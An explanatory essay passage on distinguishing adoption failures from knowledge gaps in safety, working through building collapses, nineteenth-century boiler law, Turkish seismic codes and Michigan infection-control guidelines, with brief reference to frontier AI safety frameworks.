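# When a safety failure counts as an adoption failure: the role of codified consensus practice, and whether frontier AI has any

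## What an adoption failure is and why the label may need a written standard

An adoption failure is a harm that occurred because somebody did not apply a known, available precaution. If nobody yet knew a precaution that would have prevented the harm, it is a knowledge gap. Writers on safety in medicine, nuclear power and business have made roughly this distinction for about fifty years, under various names. According to one argument, the term "adoption failure" makes sense only in a field with a settled written standard, such as a building code or a clinical guideline, that an outsider can use to check what people did. This argument matters most in young fields, and people now dispute how it applies to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

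The collapse of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, is a fairly clean adoption failure. Part of the building fell on 24 June 2021 and killed 98 people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), examined two dozen scenarios for where and why the collapse started. It concluded that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck failed about three weeks earlier, and that the rest of the deck was too weak to carry the extra load because of problems in the original design and construction. In some places the design provided less than half the strength that the building code of the day required, according to ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026). Corroded steel and later landscaping made the original shortfall worse.

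The Northridge earthquake, which struck the Los Angeles area on 17 January 1994, exposed a knowledge gap. Engineers had for years used a particular welded connection to join the beams and columns of steel-framed buildings. Reis and Bonowitz, in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, note that the Uniform Building Code prescribed it for earthquake zones from 1985 to 1994. Engineers expected the steel to bend and absorb the shaking. Instead, inspectors found visible fractures at the connections in more than 20 buildings, according to Structure magazine's *The Earthquake-Resisting System that Surprised the Profession*, and ultrasonic tests found suspect flaws in well over 100. Later research traced the damage to the geometry of the connection, along with poor welding and inadequate inspection. Some of the damage therefore counts as an adoption failure,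 but an engineer who followed the code still built in the main weakness.

The label matters because people use it to decide where effort goes next. If people knew the precaution and left it out, the remedy is enforcement and incentives, such as inspections, penalties and money for compliance. If nobody knew, stricter enforcement is useless or harmful, and before 1994 it would have produced more of the same bad joints. After Northridge, officials removed the connection from the code, and a group of engineering bodies carried out $12 million of research that led to new design guidelines in 2000. After Surfside, Florida legislators required condominium associations to hold reserves for major repairs. This response suits an adoption failure, although it addresses upkeep and would not have caught a design that was under strength when the building opened.

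### The argument for requiring a written standard

The difficult word in the definition of an adoption failure is "known". After almost any disaster, someone turns out to have had doubts beforehand. Structure magazine reports that some engineers had seen problems with the Northridge connection and that people had found a few fractures after earthquakes in 1971 and 1989, but that the profession did not understand what the fractures meant and nobody spread the news. One structural engineer told the Los Angeles Times that small cracks from earlier earthquakes might have escaped notice because people thought them so unlikely that no one looked. If one person's doubt were enough to make a danger known, nearly every accident, including Northridge, would be an adoption failure, and the label would no longer help distinguish one kind of accident from another. The first step of the argument is therefore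 that "known" must mean known to the community of people whose job it was to apply the precaution.

Second, a dated written standard is a public record of what that community knew and when. One of the leaders of the Surfside investigation told the Miami Herald that the investigators had compared the tower's design with the building codes of 1980 and the reinforced-concrete standards of the period. The firms that designed and built the tower no longer exist, but forty years later the investigators could still say how strong the designers should have made it, without having to guess what a careful engineer of the time would have thought.

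Third, without a written standard, nobody can check a charge of adoption failure, because each side has only its own account of what everyone in the field knew. An accuser who knows the outcome can pick the one warning that proved right and ignore the many that did not. The accused can reply that nobody serious in the field believed that warning at the time.

The first two steps look sound. The third is weaker, because a standard is not the only dated public record. Journal articles, incident reports and the manuals of rival firms can also show what a trade knew, if less neatly. There is also a gap between "nobody can check whether this was an adoption failure" and "this was not an adoption failure". Two claims therefore need separating:

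- The strong version holds that there can be no adoption failure without codified consensus practice.
- The weak version holds that codified consensus practice is the best evidence of an adoption failure, but not the only evidence.

The strong version gives firms fair notice of what others will hold them to and helps protect them from being judged in hindsight. But it also means that a trade which never writes anything down can never be guilty of an adoption failure. The standard challenge on this point is an American court case about tugboats without radios. The three steps as they stand support only the weak version. To reach the strong one, a defender has to add the strong claim that no other kind of record could ever serve the same purpose.

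### What makes practice codified and agreed

Codified consensus practice means written, dated precautions that a competent body has agreed on and that are specific enough to check conduct against. The international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, have defined something close to this for decades, and their definitions include most of the features to look for.

- It is written. An early definition by ISO (1976) also required that the document be available to the public. That matters here, because a firm's private manual proves only what the firm knew.
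- A competent body has adopted it. The definition in Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, calls for consensus and for approval by a recognised body. The bar can be high: ISO/IEC (1994) required the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies voting, and the ISO/IEC procedures treat consensus as requiring the resolution of substantial objections.
- It has a date, so that nobody can hold a designer of 1980 to the code of 2020.
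- It is specific. Two people who disagree about blame should still be able to agree on whether the conduct met it. An instruction such as "proceed with due caution" fails this test however many bodies endorse it.
- Evidence supports it. A note to the Electropedia definition recommends that standards rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience".

That definition does not require a date or specificity, and it includes loose guidelines. Those two requirements come from how an investigator wants to use the document. The evidence requirement is a matter of degree, and meeting it does not guarantee that a standard is right. The Northridge connection, for example, failed even though published laboratory tests from 1972 supported it.

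### Errors, violations and failures at the frontier

*Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent deviations" from safety procedures, rules and regulations. Errors are unintended slips, lapses and mistakes. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* links violations more to attitudes and social pressures, and errors more to limits on how well people process information. A remedy for one may therefore do little for the other.

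A violation requires a rule, and under the strong version, so does an adoption failure. But the two categories only partly overlap. A worker who forgets a required check commits an error in Reason's sense, rather than a violation. If someone is hurt as a result, the harm is still an adoption failure, because the precaution was known and available but missing.

Reason's observation that any situation may have good rules, bad rules or no rules is more useful for classifying harms. The emergency procedure on the Piper Alpha oil platform was a bad rule. It told staff to gather in the galley area, and when the platform caught fire in July 1988, most of those who obeyed died there, while the divers who disobeyed and climbed down were among the survivors. A rule can also be correct but unworkable. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but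 some couplings were too short to connect any other way. The precaution was known, but it is doubtful whether it was available to a shunter who had to connect those wagons.

Bad rules may also be a more common cause of failure than rule-breaking. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, reports an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983–84, which found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them. Of those problems, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 16% were failures to follow procedures, or about 8% of all root causes. The figures are old and come from one industry, but they suggest that someone investigating harm in a field with written rules should not assume that the rules were broken.

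The label also does not have to apply to the person nearest the accident. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts a "person approach", which concentrates on the unsafe acts of front-line staff, with a "system approach". The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, contrary to shipping regulations. The crew had two officers to supervise three widely spaced operations, and management had earlier refused a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the cost. The company later fitted such lights to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. Sailing with the doors open is an adoption failure on either version. If no regulation required the lights, the strong version cannot count management's refusal, and that seems the wrong result.

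Medicine has a similar distinction. In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility*, Gorovitz and MacIntyre describe a view they found among scientists, that every error comes from either ignorance, meaning the limits of present science, or ineptitude, meaning the wilfulness or negligence of the person involved. This is close to the split between knowledge gap and adoption failure. They rejected the view as incomplete and added "necessary fallibility", which arises because a doctor treats a particular patient and general knowledge never fully predicts a particular case. Their example was smallpox vaccination, which by their figure harmed about one person in 1,200, with no way of telling beforehand which one. Such an injury fits the definition of a knowledge gap, since nobody knew a precaution, but research may never close that gap. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*,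 objected that this account has counterintuitive consequences and proposed a different philosophical basis for a theory of medical error.

Gorovitz and MacIntyre also argued for written standards. In their view, once a profession has specified its canons of good practice, whether a doctor honoured them "becomes a simple matter of fact" that doesn't depend on what later happens to the patient, since a doctor can injure a patient without breaking the canons and can also break them harmlessly. Their argument is that standards make culpable error easy to identify, which does not show that culpable error cannot exist without them.

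In *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, the Harvard professor Amy Edmondson (2011) placed organisational failures on a range from "deviations from spec" in routine operations, through the failures of complex systems, to failures at the frontier of knowledge. Training and checklists suit the routine kind, while the right response at the frontier, where nobody can know the answer in advance, is a well-designed experiment. People are bad at telling the kinds apart. The executives Edmondson questioned typically guessed that 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy but that 70% to 90% were treated as if they were, so many failures went unreported. These figures are impressions from interviews, not measurements, but they suggest that the more common mistake is to blame too readily. Edmondson still considered it an unintelligent failure to run an experiment on a larger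 scale than necessary, even where no specification exists, which is a difficulty for the strong version.

### The five questions

The argument can be applied as a test of five questions, asked in order. If the answers to the first four are all yes, the harm is an adoption failure under either version of the argument. If the answer to the first, second or fourth is no, no applicable standard existed. The test then ends under the strong version but continues to the fifth question under the weak one. If the answer to the third is no, departure from the standard does not explain the harm.

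1. Was the precaution in a written standard in force at the time? For the strength of the Surfside pool deck, it was.
2. Was the standard agreed and sound? The Northridge connection had the agreement of the code-writers and was unsound.
3. Did the people responsible depart from it, and would following it have prevented the harm? Both halves need evidence. NIST found that the safety margins at Surfside were "too narrow from the start", which is good evidence, though short of proof, that a deck built to code would have held.
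4. Did it cover this case? Authors of procedures, as Reason points out, can only address situations that they know or can foresee.
5. If there was no applicable standard, was the omission still inexcusable? *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination by genetically modified crops, takes a test from the philosopher FitzPatrick: ignorance is culpable if one could reasonably expect the person, with those abilities and opportunities, to have taken steps to correct it. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* separates the reckless, who know they are running an unjustifiable risk, from the negligent, who do not know but should. Someone who neither knew nor should have known is blameless, and a harm of that sort goes back among the knowledge gaps.

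## Finding the written standard and the date it took effect

The first of the five questions is whether the precaution was in a written standard in force at the time. Steam boilers are a useful practice case because the explosions, discoveries and rules can all be dated, and the dates are far apart. Boiler explosions had several causes, and the change from knowledge gap to adoption failure came at a different date for each. For most of these causes, leading engineers could name a precaution by 1817. American law did not require those precautions on passenger steamboats until 1853, and Massachusetts had no strict rules for factory boilers until 1908.

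The water in a working boiler is far above its ordinary boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under pressure. Marten explained in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) that when the shell tears, the pressure drops and the water gives off a large volume of steam, which causes most of the damage. The handbook *Steam* cites an estimate that a cubic foot of water heated under 60 to 70 pounds per square inch holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

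### Did the rules have to wait for the science?

James Watt's engines ran at 5 to 15 psi. Watt opposed higher pressures because of the danger of explosion, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson used this history to warn software engineers in an essay in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers tried to make boilers safer with safety valves, which release steam at a set pressure, and lead plugs, which melt if the boiler overheats. Leveson argued that explosions kept increasing because nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler until well after 1850. She also wrote in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that engineers needed that understanding before they could develop procedures that cut the accident rate.

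If that is right, most explosions in the first half of the century resulted from gaps in knowledge, and earlier rules would have done little good. We can check this against a British inquiry of 1817.

That spring a steamboat boiler exploded at Norwich and killed eleven people. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one MP blamed cast iron in the boiler and two others blamed the handling of the safety valve. The House of Commons set up a committee, which questioned engineers. Partington printed an abstract of their evidence in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (1822).

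The engineers already knew a good deal. Bryan Donkin, who had inspected the wreck, found that somebody had replaced one wrought-iron end of the boiler with cast iron, which he considered dangerous at high pressure. He also said that fire steadily weakened any boiler, and that he had known one to wear out in six months. Timothy Bramah recommended two safety valves, one of them locked and checked often. John Taylor said that boilers often lost strength when the water fell too low, and proposed a lead rivet in the bottom that would melt and let steam put out the fire.

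According to Marten, the committee recommended wrought iron, inspection, testing and two safety valves, each loaded to a third of the test pressure. Hansard records that its chairman introduced a bill covering much of this in July and that the Commons put it off for three months. Parliament did not enact the recommendations. In the same year, a Philadelphia committee proposed boiler tests and a locked second valve, but the state legislature ignored the proposal, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

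The witnesses of 1817 disagreed on some points. Bramah thought no guard could make a high-pressure engine safe on a boat, while Taylor thought high-pressure boilers could be as safe as any other. Their tests were also imperfect. One of Taylor's boilers passed a water test at 100 psi but later broke under less than 20 psi of steam, because heat had made its cast iron expand unevenly. Still, a locked valve works regardless of what its owner believes about steam.

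### What the experiments of the 1830s added

Explosions continued, and the US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, with 2,562 people killed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes a later historian's estimate of about 3,270 deaths for the same period.

In 1830, after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps sixty people at Memphis, the federal government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. The experimenters watched water and steam in a small glass boiler, burst other boilers in a quarry and measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. They disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated. They also showed that a boiler could burst from a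 slow rise in pressure as well as a sudden one, and that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure instead of raising it.

The experiments support Leveson on one point. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in a fusible plug, so the remaining alloy no longer melted at the right temperature. The Institute's Alexander Dallas Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube. So in 1817 engineers knew the idea of the plug but did not have a reliable version of it. The strength tests also mattered, because a rule about plate thickness needs numbers.

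The Institute sent its reports to Congress in 1836 and 1837, with proposals for inspection, minimum standards and penalties. The findings spread slowly. Langlois and colleagues note that, apart from instalments in the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed, and that it did not circulate widely until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts in 10,000 copies. As late as 1866 an English jury blamed an explosion on decomposed steam. But steamboat crews already knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, although they could not explain why.

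### Two steamboat laws, fourteen years apart

After the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people, Congress finally acted. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, approved that July, required an inspector to examine boilers every six months and certify an opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use". The act set no pressure limit, plate thickness or test, though it did order crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. It made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but gave owners very little instruction on how to prevent one.

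The owner also paid the inspector five dollars a visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. According to a document printed for the U.S. Congress soon afterwards, the law "falls far short" of protecting the public, and there were 41 accidents on western waters in 1839 alone. For an explosion in 1840, the answer to question 1 under the 1838 Act is yes for opening the valve at a stop and no for almost everything else about the boiler.

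The law the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852 was specific enough to check conduct against. The witnesses of 1817 would have been familiar with most of its precautions.

| Cause of explosion | Precaution proposed in 1817 | Rule for US passenger steamboats from 1853 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess pressure | A second safety valve, kept locked | Inspectors could put one valve out of the crew's reach; deliberately overloading a valve became a crime |
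| Brittle material | Wrought iron instead of cast iron | Wrought-iron plates, stamped with the maker's name and the quality |
| Low water | A lead plug that melts when the water leaves it | Fusible alloys, and water at least four inches above the flue (the pipe carrying hot gas through the boiler) |
| Weak plates or joints | A test under water pressure | A test at one and a half times working pressure; for a standard high-pressure boiler, quarter-inch plate and a limit of 110 psi |
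| Corrosion and wear | Inspection | A new inspection and pressure test every year |

Even this law took effect in stages. The inspectors' appointments began at once, but the safety rules took effect on 1 January 1853 in nine southern and western districts, including New Orleans and St Louis, and on 1 March everywhere else. A boiler that burst in New York in February 1853 would have failed six months after Congress passed the rules but before they applied there.

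Langlois and colleagues' figures for the western rivers work out to 16 explosions in 1852 and five in 1853, with deaths falling from about 240 to ten. Single years are a poor guide, since one explosion could kill a hundred people. Travel had also been getting safer, with explosions per million person-miles falling by about 90% between 1825 and 1852. Langlois and colleagues therefore tested whether each law changed that trend. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 Act, the rate dropped well below the earlier trend. In 1853 it was 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, against a projected 0.0095. In 1860 it was again 0.0022, but the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037. Their paper was a first draft, and some of the drop may be due to a new pump, already spreading before 1852, that kept boilers full while a boat was docked.

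Even with that discount, the result counts against Leveson's stronger claim. Accident rates fell sharply once somebody enforced precautions that engineers had described 35 years earlier. Leveson's essay in the IEEE PSES newsletter offers a second explanation that fits better: badly trained operators had a financial motive to override the safety devices, and legislators were reluctant to interfere with private business. *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, a letter published in Scientific American, describes crews who hung extra weight on the valves to keep another boat from beating them. The claim that rules waited for science holds for fusible plugs and probably for the exact strength of plates, but it fails for overloaded valves and cast iron, and mostly fails for low water.

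Under the strong version of the argument, explosions on American passenger steamboats became adoption failures in 1853. Under the weak version, an engineer who had followed the London inquiry and still tied down a valve in 1818 could already be responsible for an adoption failure. For an apprentice on the Ohio River, the date is later and harder to determine because it depends on what they could reasonably have learned.

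### Factory boilers and the code of 1914

The 1852 Act covered only steamboats, and factory boilers continued to explode. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had about half the population and had enforced high standards since the later nineteenth century. These figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in use in each country, but they suggest that many of the American deaths could have been prevented with methods already in use elsewhere.

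The explosion that did most to change American rules is harder to classify. On 20 March 1905, an old backup boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and shot up through the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Thomson (2013) recounts in *Learning from Ignorance* that an inspector had examined the boiler the previous December, and that the official finding was a "hidden defect" with no evidence of criminal liability. Inspectors then could do little more than look at the metal, and dye that reveals fine surface cracks came into use only in the 1940s. If the defect was invisible, the Grover deaths were closer to the result of a knowledge gap than most other boiler deaths that year, although a factory owner might still have questioned keeping such an old boiler in service.

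After another explosion, at a shoe factory in Lynn in December 1906, a five-member Board of Boiler Rules drew up requirements that Massachusetts enacted in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed its own committee in 1911. It issued a national boiler code in 1914 and published it in 1915. Among other things, the code defined the maximum allowable working pressure, the minimum spacing between rows of rivets and the minimum capacity of relief valves. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law. The code therefore has at least two dates for any given boiler, the date the profession agreed on it (1914) and the date the local legislature made it compulsory.

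### Which documents count, and for how much

Someone looking for a written standard will usually find several documents, and they do not all carry the same weight. In descending order of force they are:

1. A statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under one. It binds everyone within its scope from the day it takes effect. Under the 1852 Act, a person who deliberately overloaded a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison.
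2. A technical standard, such as the ASME code. Experts agree on it through a formal procedure, but it binds people only when a law or a contract adopts it.
3. A professional guideline. The Franklin Institute's proposals of 1836 were close to this: a competent body's advice, which nobody had to follow.
4. Trade custom, meaning what firms usually do. It may never reach paper, and it can be dangerous, as the weighted valves were.
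5. A firm's own policy. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton declined to build high-pressure engines, but that bound none of their competitors. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks start at this level, though a law can raise them above it.

Private contracts can move a document up the list. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured only boilers it had inspected. Owners had to accept further inspections to stay insured, even though no legislature had ordered them.

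A document's legal force doesn't determine its value as evidence. The Act of 1838 outranks the Franklin Institute's proposals, but an investigator would learn much more about what careful engineers knew in 1838 from the proposals. A low-ranking document can also be decisive against the firm that wrote it, since the firm can hardly claim not to have known what its own manual said. It is therefore worth searching all five levels, even after finding a statute, and recording who agreed to each document, when they published it and when it became binding.

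Section 30 of the 1852 Act made owners liable for harm to passengers caused by breaking the rules or by "known defects or imperfections" in the boat's machinery or hull. An owner could therefore obey every rule and still be liable for a defect the owner knew about. This counts against the strong version, because legislators writing one of the first detailed safety codes in the United States assumed that people could be at fault even if they followed it.

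### When a code exists but does not protect anyone

A standard can be in force and still not apply to the thing that failed. The 1852 Act exempted ferries, tugs and small canal steamers, and cargo boats stayed under the weak 1838 system for years. Building codes leave a larger gap because buildings last so long. A code normally governs new construction, so owners may lawfully keep using older buildings that would be illegal to build today.

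The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 in southern Turkey, of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5, show how much it matters which standard was in force. They killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and thousands in Syria. Turkey has had written seismic rules since the 1940s and has revised them repeatedly. For most modern buildings, the relevant codes are those of 1975, 1998, 2007 and 2018. The 1998 code brought Turkish requirements broadly into line with international practice and put much more emphasis on reinforcement that lets a concrete frame bend without breaking apart. The 2018 code took effect on 1 January 2019, about nine months after publication.

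President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that 98% of the collapsed buildings dated from before 1999. Many people took this to mean that the old buildings fell and the modern code worked. The figure came from a government with an interest in the answer, and it supports less than it appears to:

- "Before 1999" does not mean "before there was a code". Designers of an apartment block built in 1985 had to follow the code of 1975, and investigators can check whether they did.
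- The percentage means little without the age of the buildings that stayed up. If nearly all the buildings in a district are old, nearly all its collapsed buildings will be old too.
- Tens of thousands of buildings collapsed, so the remaining 2% would still be several hundred. One newer building that fell was the Rönesans Rezidans in Antakya, a 12-storey block from about 2013, where more than 200 people died.

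The year of construction is also only a rough guide to the code that applied. Designers normally follow the code in force when they apply for a permit, so a building finished in 1999 might lawfully follow the 1975 code.

A building code and the system for enforcing it can take effect at different times. After an earthquake near İzmit killed more than 17,000 people in 1999, Turkey passed a law in 2001 that put licensed private firms in charge of inspecting construction. The law at first applied in only 19 of the country's 81 provinces, including Hatay and Gaziantep. It was not extended to Kahramanmaraş, Adıyaman and Malatya, all badly hit in 2023, until 2011. For a block built in Kahramanmaraş in 2005, the answer to question 1 is still yes, because the 1998 code applied there. A breach of the code is not a knowledge gap just because inspection was weak, but the officials who left the builder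 unchecked failed to apply the precaution too.

The government also granted amnesties. The 2018 amnesty let owners pay to register buildings that had been built without permits or in breach of them. The state did not require an engineer to check these buildings first, and left earthquake safety to the owner. Registration legalized a building without strengthening it, so an investigator could not have told from valid papers whether the building met the code.

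Older buildings that complied with the code of their day are the hardest to classify. The 2007 code included a chapter on how to assess and strengthen existing buildings, so by then the precaution was known and official. But the chapter gave engineers a method without requiring most owners to use it. If such a building collapsed in 2023, its designer had still followed the code that applied at the time, so under the strong version no one is responsible for an adoption failure. The weak version leaves open whether the owner, or a government that knew where the fault lines were, should have acted on the chapter.

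## Checking that the standard was sound and that it was not followed

After finding a dated standard, we still need to check whether it was agreed and sound, and whether people caused the harm by departing from it. Medicine is a good field for practising both checks because guideline writers publish a grade for the evidence behind each piece of advice, and researchers sometimes go on to test the advice on thousands of patients. In the 2000s, intensive care units in Michigan were neglecting sound advice on preventing infections, while doctors who followed official advice on heart drugs before surgery may have caused deaths.

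### How guideline writers grade their evidence

A clinical guideline is a medical body's advice to doctors on how to treat a condition. The best-known guidelines on heart disease come from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) and, jointly, from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA). For each guideline, a committee of specialists reviews the research, weighs benefits against risks and writes recommendations, often more than a hundred.

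The committee gives each recommendation a class, which shows how firmly the committee advises the treatment, and a level, which shows what kind of evidence supports that advice. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) sets out the scales as follows.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Class I | Evidence or general agreement that the treatment is useful ("should do") |
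| Class IIa | Evidence or opinion conflicts, but most of it favours the treatment |
| Class IIb | The treatment's usefulness is less well established |
| Class III | Evidence or general agreement that the treatment is not useful and may do harm ("should not do") |
| Level A | Several randomised trials, or one large one |
| Level B | A single randomised trial, or observational studies |
| Level C | Expert opinion only |

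In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so any large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the treatment. In an observational study, doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the people who got it may have been healthier or sicker to begin with.

Committees often give firm advice on weak evidence. Fanaroff and colleagues counted 6,329 recommendations in 51 current guidelines. Only 8.5% of the American recommendations and 14.2% of the European ones had level A evidence. Among the firmest recommendations, classes I and III, 38% of the American ones and 50% of the European ones rested only on expert opinion. The share at level A had not risen since the previous editions. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues later found much the same in 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with 14.1% of recommendations at level A and 46% at level C (*Rigour of development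 of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, 2025).

Gomes and colleagues also used the AGREE II checklist to score how carefully the committees had worked. The criteria include whether a committee searched the literature systematically, decided in advance which studies to count, sent its draft to outside reviewers and explained how it would keep the document up to date. The American guidelines averaged 36 out of 56 points and the European ones 24. The committees behind 45 of the 47 European guidelines did not report any systematic search.

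Cardiology advice can be sound without level A evidence. Some precautions are so plainly useful that nobody would run a trial in which half the patients went without them, and others address problems too rare to study that way. If question 2 required level A evidence, very few lapses in cardiology could count as adoption failures. But the grade still affects how much more work an investigator has to do. If the advice rests on several large trials, the investigator can reasonably assume that following it would have helped, but if it rests on opinion, they need separate evidence that the precaution works before blaming anyone for leaving it out.

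### Central lines in Michigan

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein near the heart to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood. In the early 2000s, American intensive care units may have had 80,000 of these infections a year, contributing to as many as 28,000 deaths, according to estimates cited in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006).

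The precautions were not new. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already recommended them, and Pronovost and colleagues picked the five that they expected to do the most good with the least trouble:

- Staff wash their hands.
- They use full barrier precautions, such as sterile gowns and drapes, while inserting the line.
- They clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
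- They avoid the femoral vein in the groin if possible.
- They take the line out as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

The project began in October 2003, and 108 intensive care units joined. Each unit kept the supplies on one cart and used a checklist. Nurses and other staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Teams discussed daily whether each patient still needed the line, and they received regular reports of their own infection rates.

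The analysis covers the 103 units, at 67 hospitals, that reported data. Before the project, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). Within three months of full implementation the median was zero, which means at least half the units had no infections in that quarter. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated the overall fall at 66%, with a margin of error from 50% to 77%.

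The answer to question 1 is yes, and the answer to question 2 appears to be yes. Question 3 is harder than it seems because the researchers could not afford to watch staff insert lines, so they never measured how often staff followed the five practices, before or after. The best direct evidence of neglect is that only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits at the start. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives and asked them to stock it, 43 hospitals had it on their central-line carts. If a written request was enough to get the antiseptic stocked, it had been available all along. This also suggests that part of the failure lay with whoever bought the supplies, not with the doctors inserting the lines.

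### What a before-and-after study can show

The Michigan study had no control group of comparable units that carried on as before, so it can show that infections fell after the project started but cannot by itself show why. Infections might have been falling everywhere. Hospitals might have joined after an unusually bad spell, in which case rates would have improved anyway. Staff might have become less willing to report infections once they knew people were watching the numbers.

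Pronovost and colleagues had reasonable replies to some of this. The units started at different times, the rates kept falling for a year and a half, and nobody saw similar drops outside Michigan. Infection-control staff independent of the units counted the infections. The participating units also held 85% of the state's intensive care beds, so they were not a small group of struggling hospitals. But 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data, and all 103 were running a wider safety programme at the same time.

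Later research mostly supports the result. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme cut infections faster than the general trend. Another analysis compared 95 of the Michigan hospitals with 364 others nearby and found fewer deaths in hospital in the Michigan group, but no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) did measure adherence, in one hospital unit in Chile. Staff followed the steps for inserting a line 95% of the time and the steps for looking after it 63% of the time. The infection rate was 1.52 per 1,000 catheter-days, against 3.48 in a comparison group.

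The most awkward result comes from England's attempt to repeat the project between 2009 and 2011. More than 200 units took part and ended with a rate of 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But they joined in stages, and the units still waiting to join the programme improved just as fast as those already in it. If all the units had joined in one group, as in Michigan, the project would have appeared very successful.

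That result counts against the programme more than against the five practices. English health officials had made very similar precautions national policy in 2007 and pressed hospitals hard to follow them, so many units had probably adopted them before the programme began. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 of the participating units and judged that 11 made little change in response to the programme. An investigator deciding whether an infection was an adoption failure needs to know whether the precautions work, not whether a particular campaign is the best way to get people to use them.

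### How many infections would compliance have prevented?

A rough answer requires three numbers: how many people are being harmed now, how often staff already take the precaution, and how much the precaution cuts the risk. The Michigan units had been reporting 695 infections a year. Nobody knows how often staff followed the five practices, so suppose it was 20% of the time, close to the 19% of hospitals that had chlorhexidine in their kits. Suppose also that the practices cut the risk by 66%, the size of the fall in Michigan, and that patients who got them were otherwise at the same risk as those who did not.

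1. Work out how many infections there would be if nobody took the precautions. Call it *H*. At 20% adherence, 80% of patients face the full risk and 20% face 34% of it, so 695 = *H* × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.34) = 0.868*H*. That makes *H* about 801.
2. Work out how many would remain if everybody took them: 801 × 0.34, or about 272.
3. Subtract. Full compliance would have prevented 695 − 272 = 423 infections a year, or 61% of the total.

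If *a* is the current rate of adherence and *e* is the fraction by which adherence cuts risk, full adherence would prevent a share *e*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ea*) of present harm. This share depends heavily on the current rate of adherence, for which the Michigan researchers had no figure.

| Adherence beforehand | Infections prevented if the precautions cut risk by 66% | Infections prevented if they cut it by 50% |
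|---|---|---|
| 20% | 423 (61%) | 309 (44%) |
| 60% | 304 (44%) | 199 (29%) |
| 90% | 113 (16%) | 63 (9%) |

If staff were already taking the precautions 90% of the time, most of the remaining infections would have happened anyway, and stricter enforcement would achieve little. The 66% fall is also only a stand-in for the precautions' full effect. It is too high if some of the fall would have happened without the project. If the precautions caused the whole fall, the figure is too low, because staff already took them some of the time before the project and probably did not follow them perfectly afterwards.

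If staff skipped the precautions and a single patient got an infection, the chance that the precautions would have prevented it is about equal to the percentage by which they reduce risk. If that figure is 66%, the omission probably made the difference, while at 50% it is as likely as not that it did. Even when an investigator can be confident that hundreds of infections in a state were adoption failures, it may be impossible to identify which ones.

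### How often doctors depart from guidelines

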